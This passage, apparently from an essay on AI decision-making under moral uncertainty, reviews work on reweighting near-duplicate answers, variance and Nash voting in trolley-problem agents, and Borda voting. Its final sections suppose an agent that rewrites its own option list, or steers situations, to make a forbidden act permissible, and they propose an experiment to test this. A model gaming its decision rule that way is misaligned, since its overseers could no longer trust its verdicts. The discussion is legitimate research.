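The copy takes most of the original's weight, and the other answers lose little of theirs. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if annotators value similar answers similarly, a close enough copy changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. On the Paris data, the weighted algorithm gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without the restaurants.

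These weights serve the same purpose as the sizes that MacAskill and colleagues give to options, but they are calculated from the list itself. Adding an answer at the empty corner (0, 1), which duplicates no existing answer, makes all four weights 0.25. The answer at (0, 0) then counts as much as the one at (1, 0), instead of one and a half times as much. If sizes were assigned independently of the list, adding an answer would not change that ratio.

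The weights also depend on textual similarity, which is a poor guide to moral similarity. "Publish the data with the patients' names" and "publish the data without the patients' names" differ by one word, but Priya's privacy theory ranks one first and the other last. The proof would still hold in the limit, but only for copies much more similar than these.

Procaccia and colleagues present the Paris experiment as an illustration and don't estimate how common near-duplicates are in real training data. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, whereas developers often use a new pair each time. Reweighting doesn't solve the problem of comparing strengths of preference. They prove that when annotators differ, no algorithm can reliably recover their average reward from their choices, even with two annotators and two answers.

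### Agents that weigh moral theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built simple agents that apply rules for moral uncertainty. They trained the agents on trolley problems in a grid world, with credence divided between utilitarianism and a deontological theory. One of their methods, variance voting, applies variance normalisation to the theories' estimates of what each action will lead to.

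In one experiment, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that both theories valued far below every other option. The agent never did so, but in many situations adding this option made it do nothing where it would otherwise have flicked the switch. The table gives the theories' values with ten people on the main track.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Flick the switch | −1 | −1 |
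| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

If we normalise within this one decision, the agent flicks the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%, and adding the doomsday option raises that threshold to about 77%. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents average the variance over all the situations they meet, so their thresholds differ. Abdullah's grant moved for the same reason when someone proposed the migraine experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman note that deleting the dominated option would work here, but they don't see how to extend this to harder cases.

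The other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to spend across a series of decisions. Doomsday did not change its choices, but it almost never chose a compromise. When the agent could push a man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing, it took the option preferred by the theory with more credence. It chose the compromise, diverting the trolley, only if the identity of the opposing theory was hidden during training.

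In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) proposed Borda voting for machines such as self-driving cars. They used 51,122 people's answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a car with failed brakes should hit, to estimate each person's credence in six moral principles. An imaginary parliament of 100 members then voted on each case. The Borda rule seemed to respect slightly more of the principles than majority voting or My Favourite Theory, but Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to call it superior. Each case had only two options, staying on course or swerving, so the study couldn't test the effect of listing two ways to swerve. They worried that the way the alternatives are described might influence the results.

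More recent work changes what the theories evaluate or how much each one counts. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, a machine compares whole plans, and each theory has its own way of comparing them. In *Accounting for Context*, the robot's credences vary with the room, so a Pareto-dominated act can win. Suppose the left room is worth 10 on a utilitarian theory and 2 on a deontological one, and the right room is worth 9 and 1. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for the left room and 0.5 for the right, the left room scores 2.8 and the right room scores 5, so the right room wins although both theories rate it lower.

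The available options can also affect these credences. Suppose people judge that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall and kill its passenger rather than hit three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car could also scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and one pedestrian. *Accounting for Context* argues that this option means the hard swerve is no longer required, and that credence in the utilitarian verdict should fall. When credences depend on the options in this way, adding an option can change the choice between two others even if the theories share a fixed unit, so expected choiceworthiness loses its main advantage.

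### The experiment that is missing

In the tests of wording and longer lists, researchers wrote the descriptions and measured how a system responded. These tests show that descriptions influence models, but not whether a model would choose a description to make a forbidden act permissible. Choi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their models write new options, but no rule restricts which acts those models may choose. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which studies honesty dilemmas, leaves even the effect of a third option outside its scope.

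Ecoffet and Lehman raise a related worry that, under Nash voting, a theory might steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has a great deal at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes. They didn't investigate this, and there seems to be no published experiment on whether an agent rewrites its own options to make more actions permissible.

Measuring a model's sensitivity to wording can't replace that experiment, because the weakness is in the Borda rule, and a model with no yes-or-no bias could still exploit it. Sophie's case would make a simple test. Researchers could give a model her three theories, her credences and the Borda rule, and ask it to list her options before it calculates the verdict. They would reward saving the five people in some runs and leaving the switch alone in others, then compare the lists. Runs with no reward would show how lopsided the model's lists are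 without an incentive.
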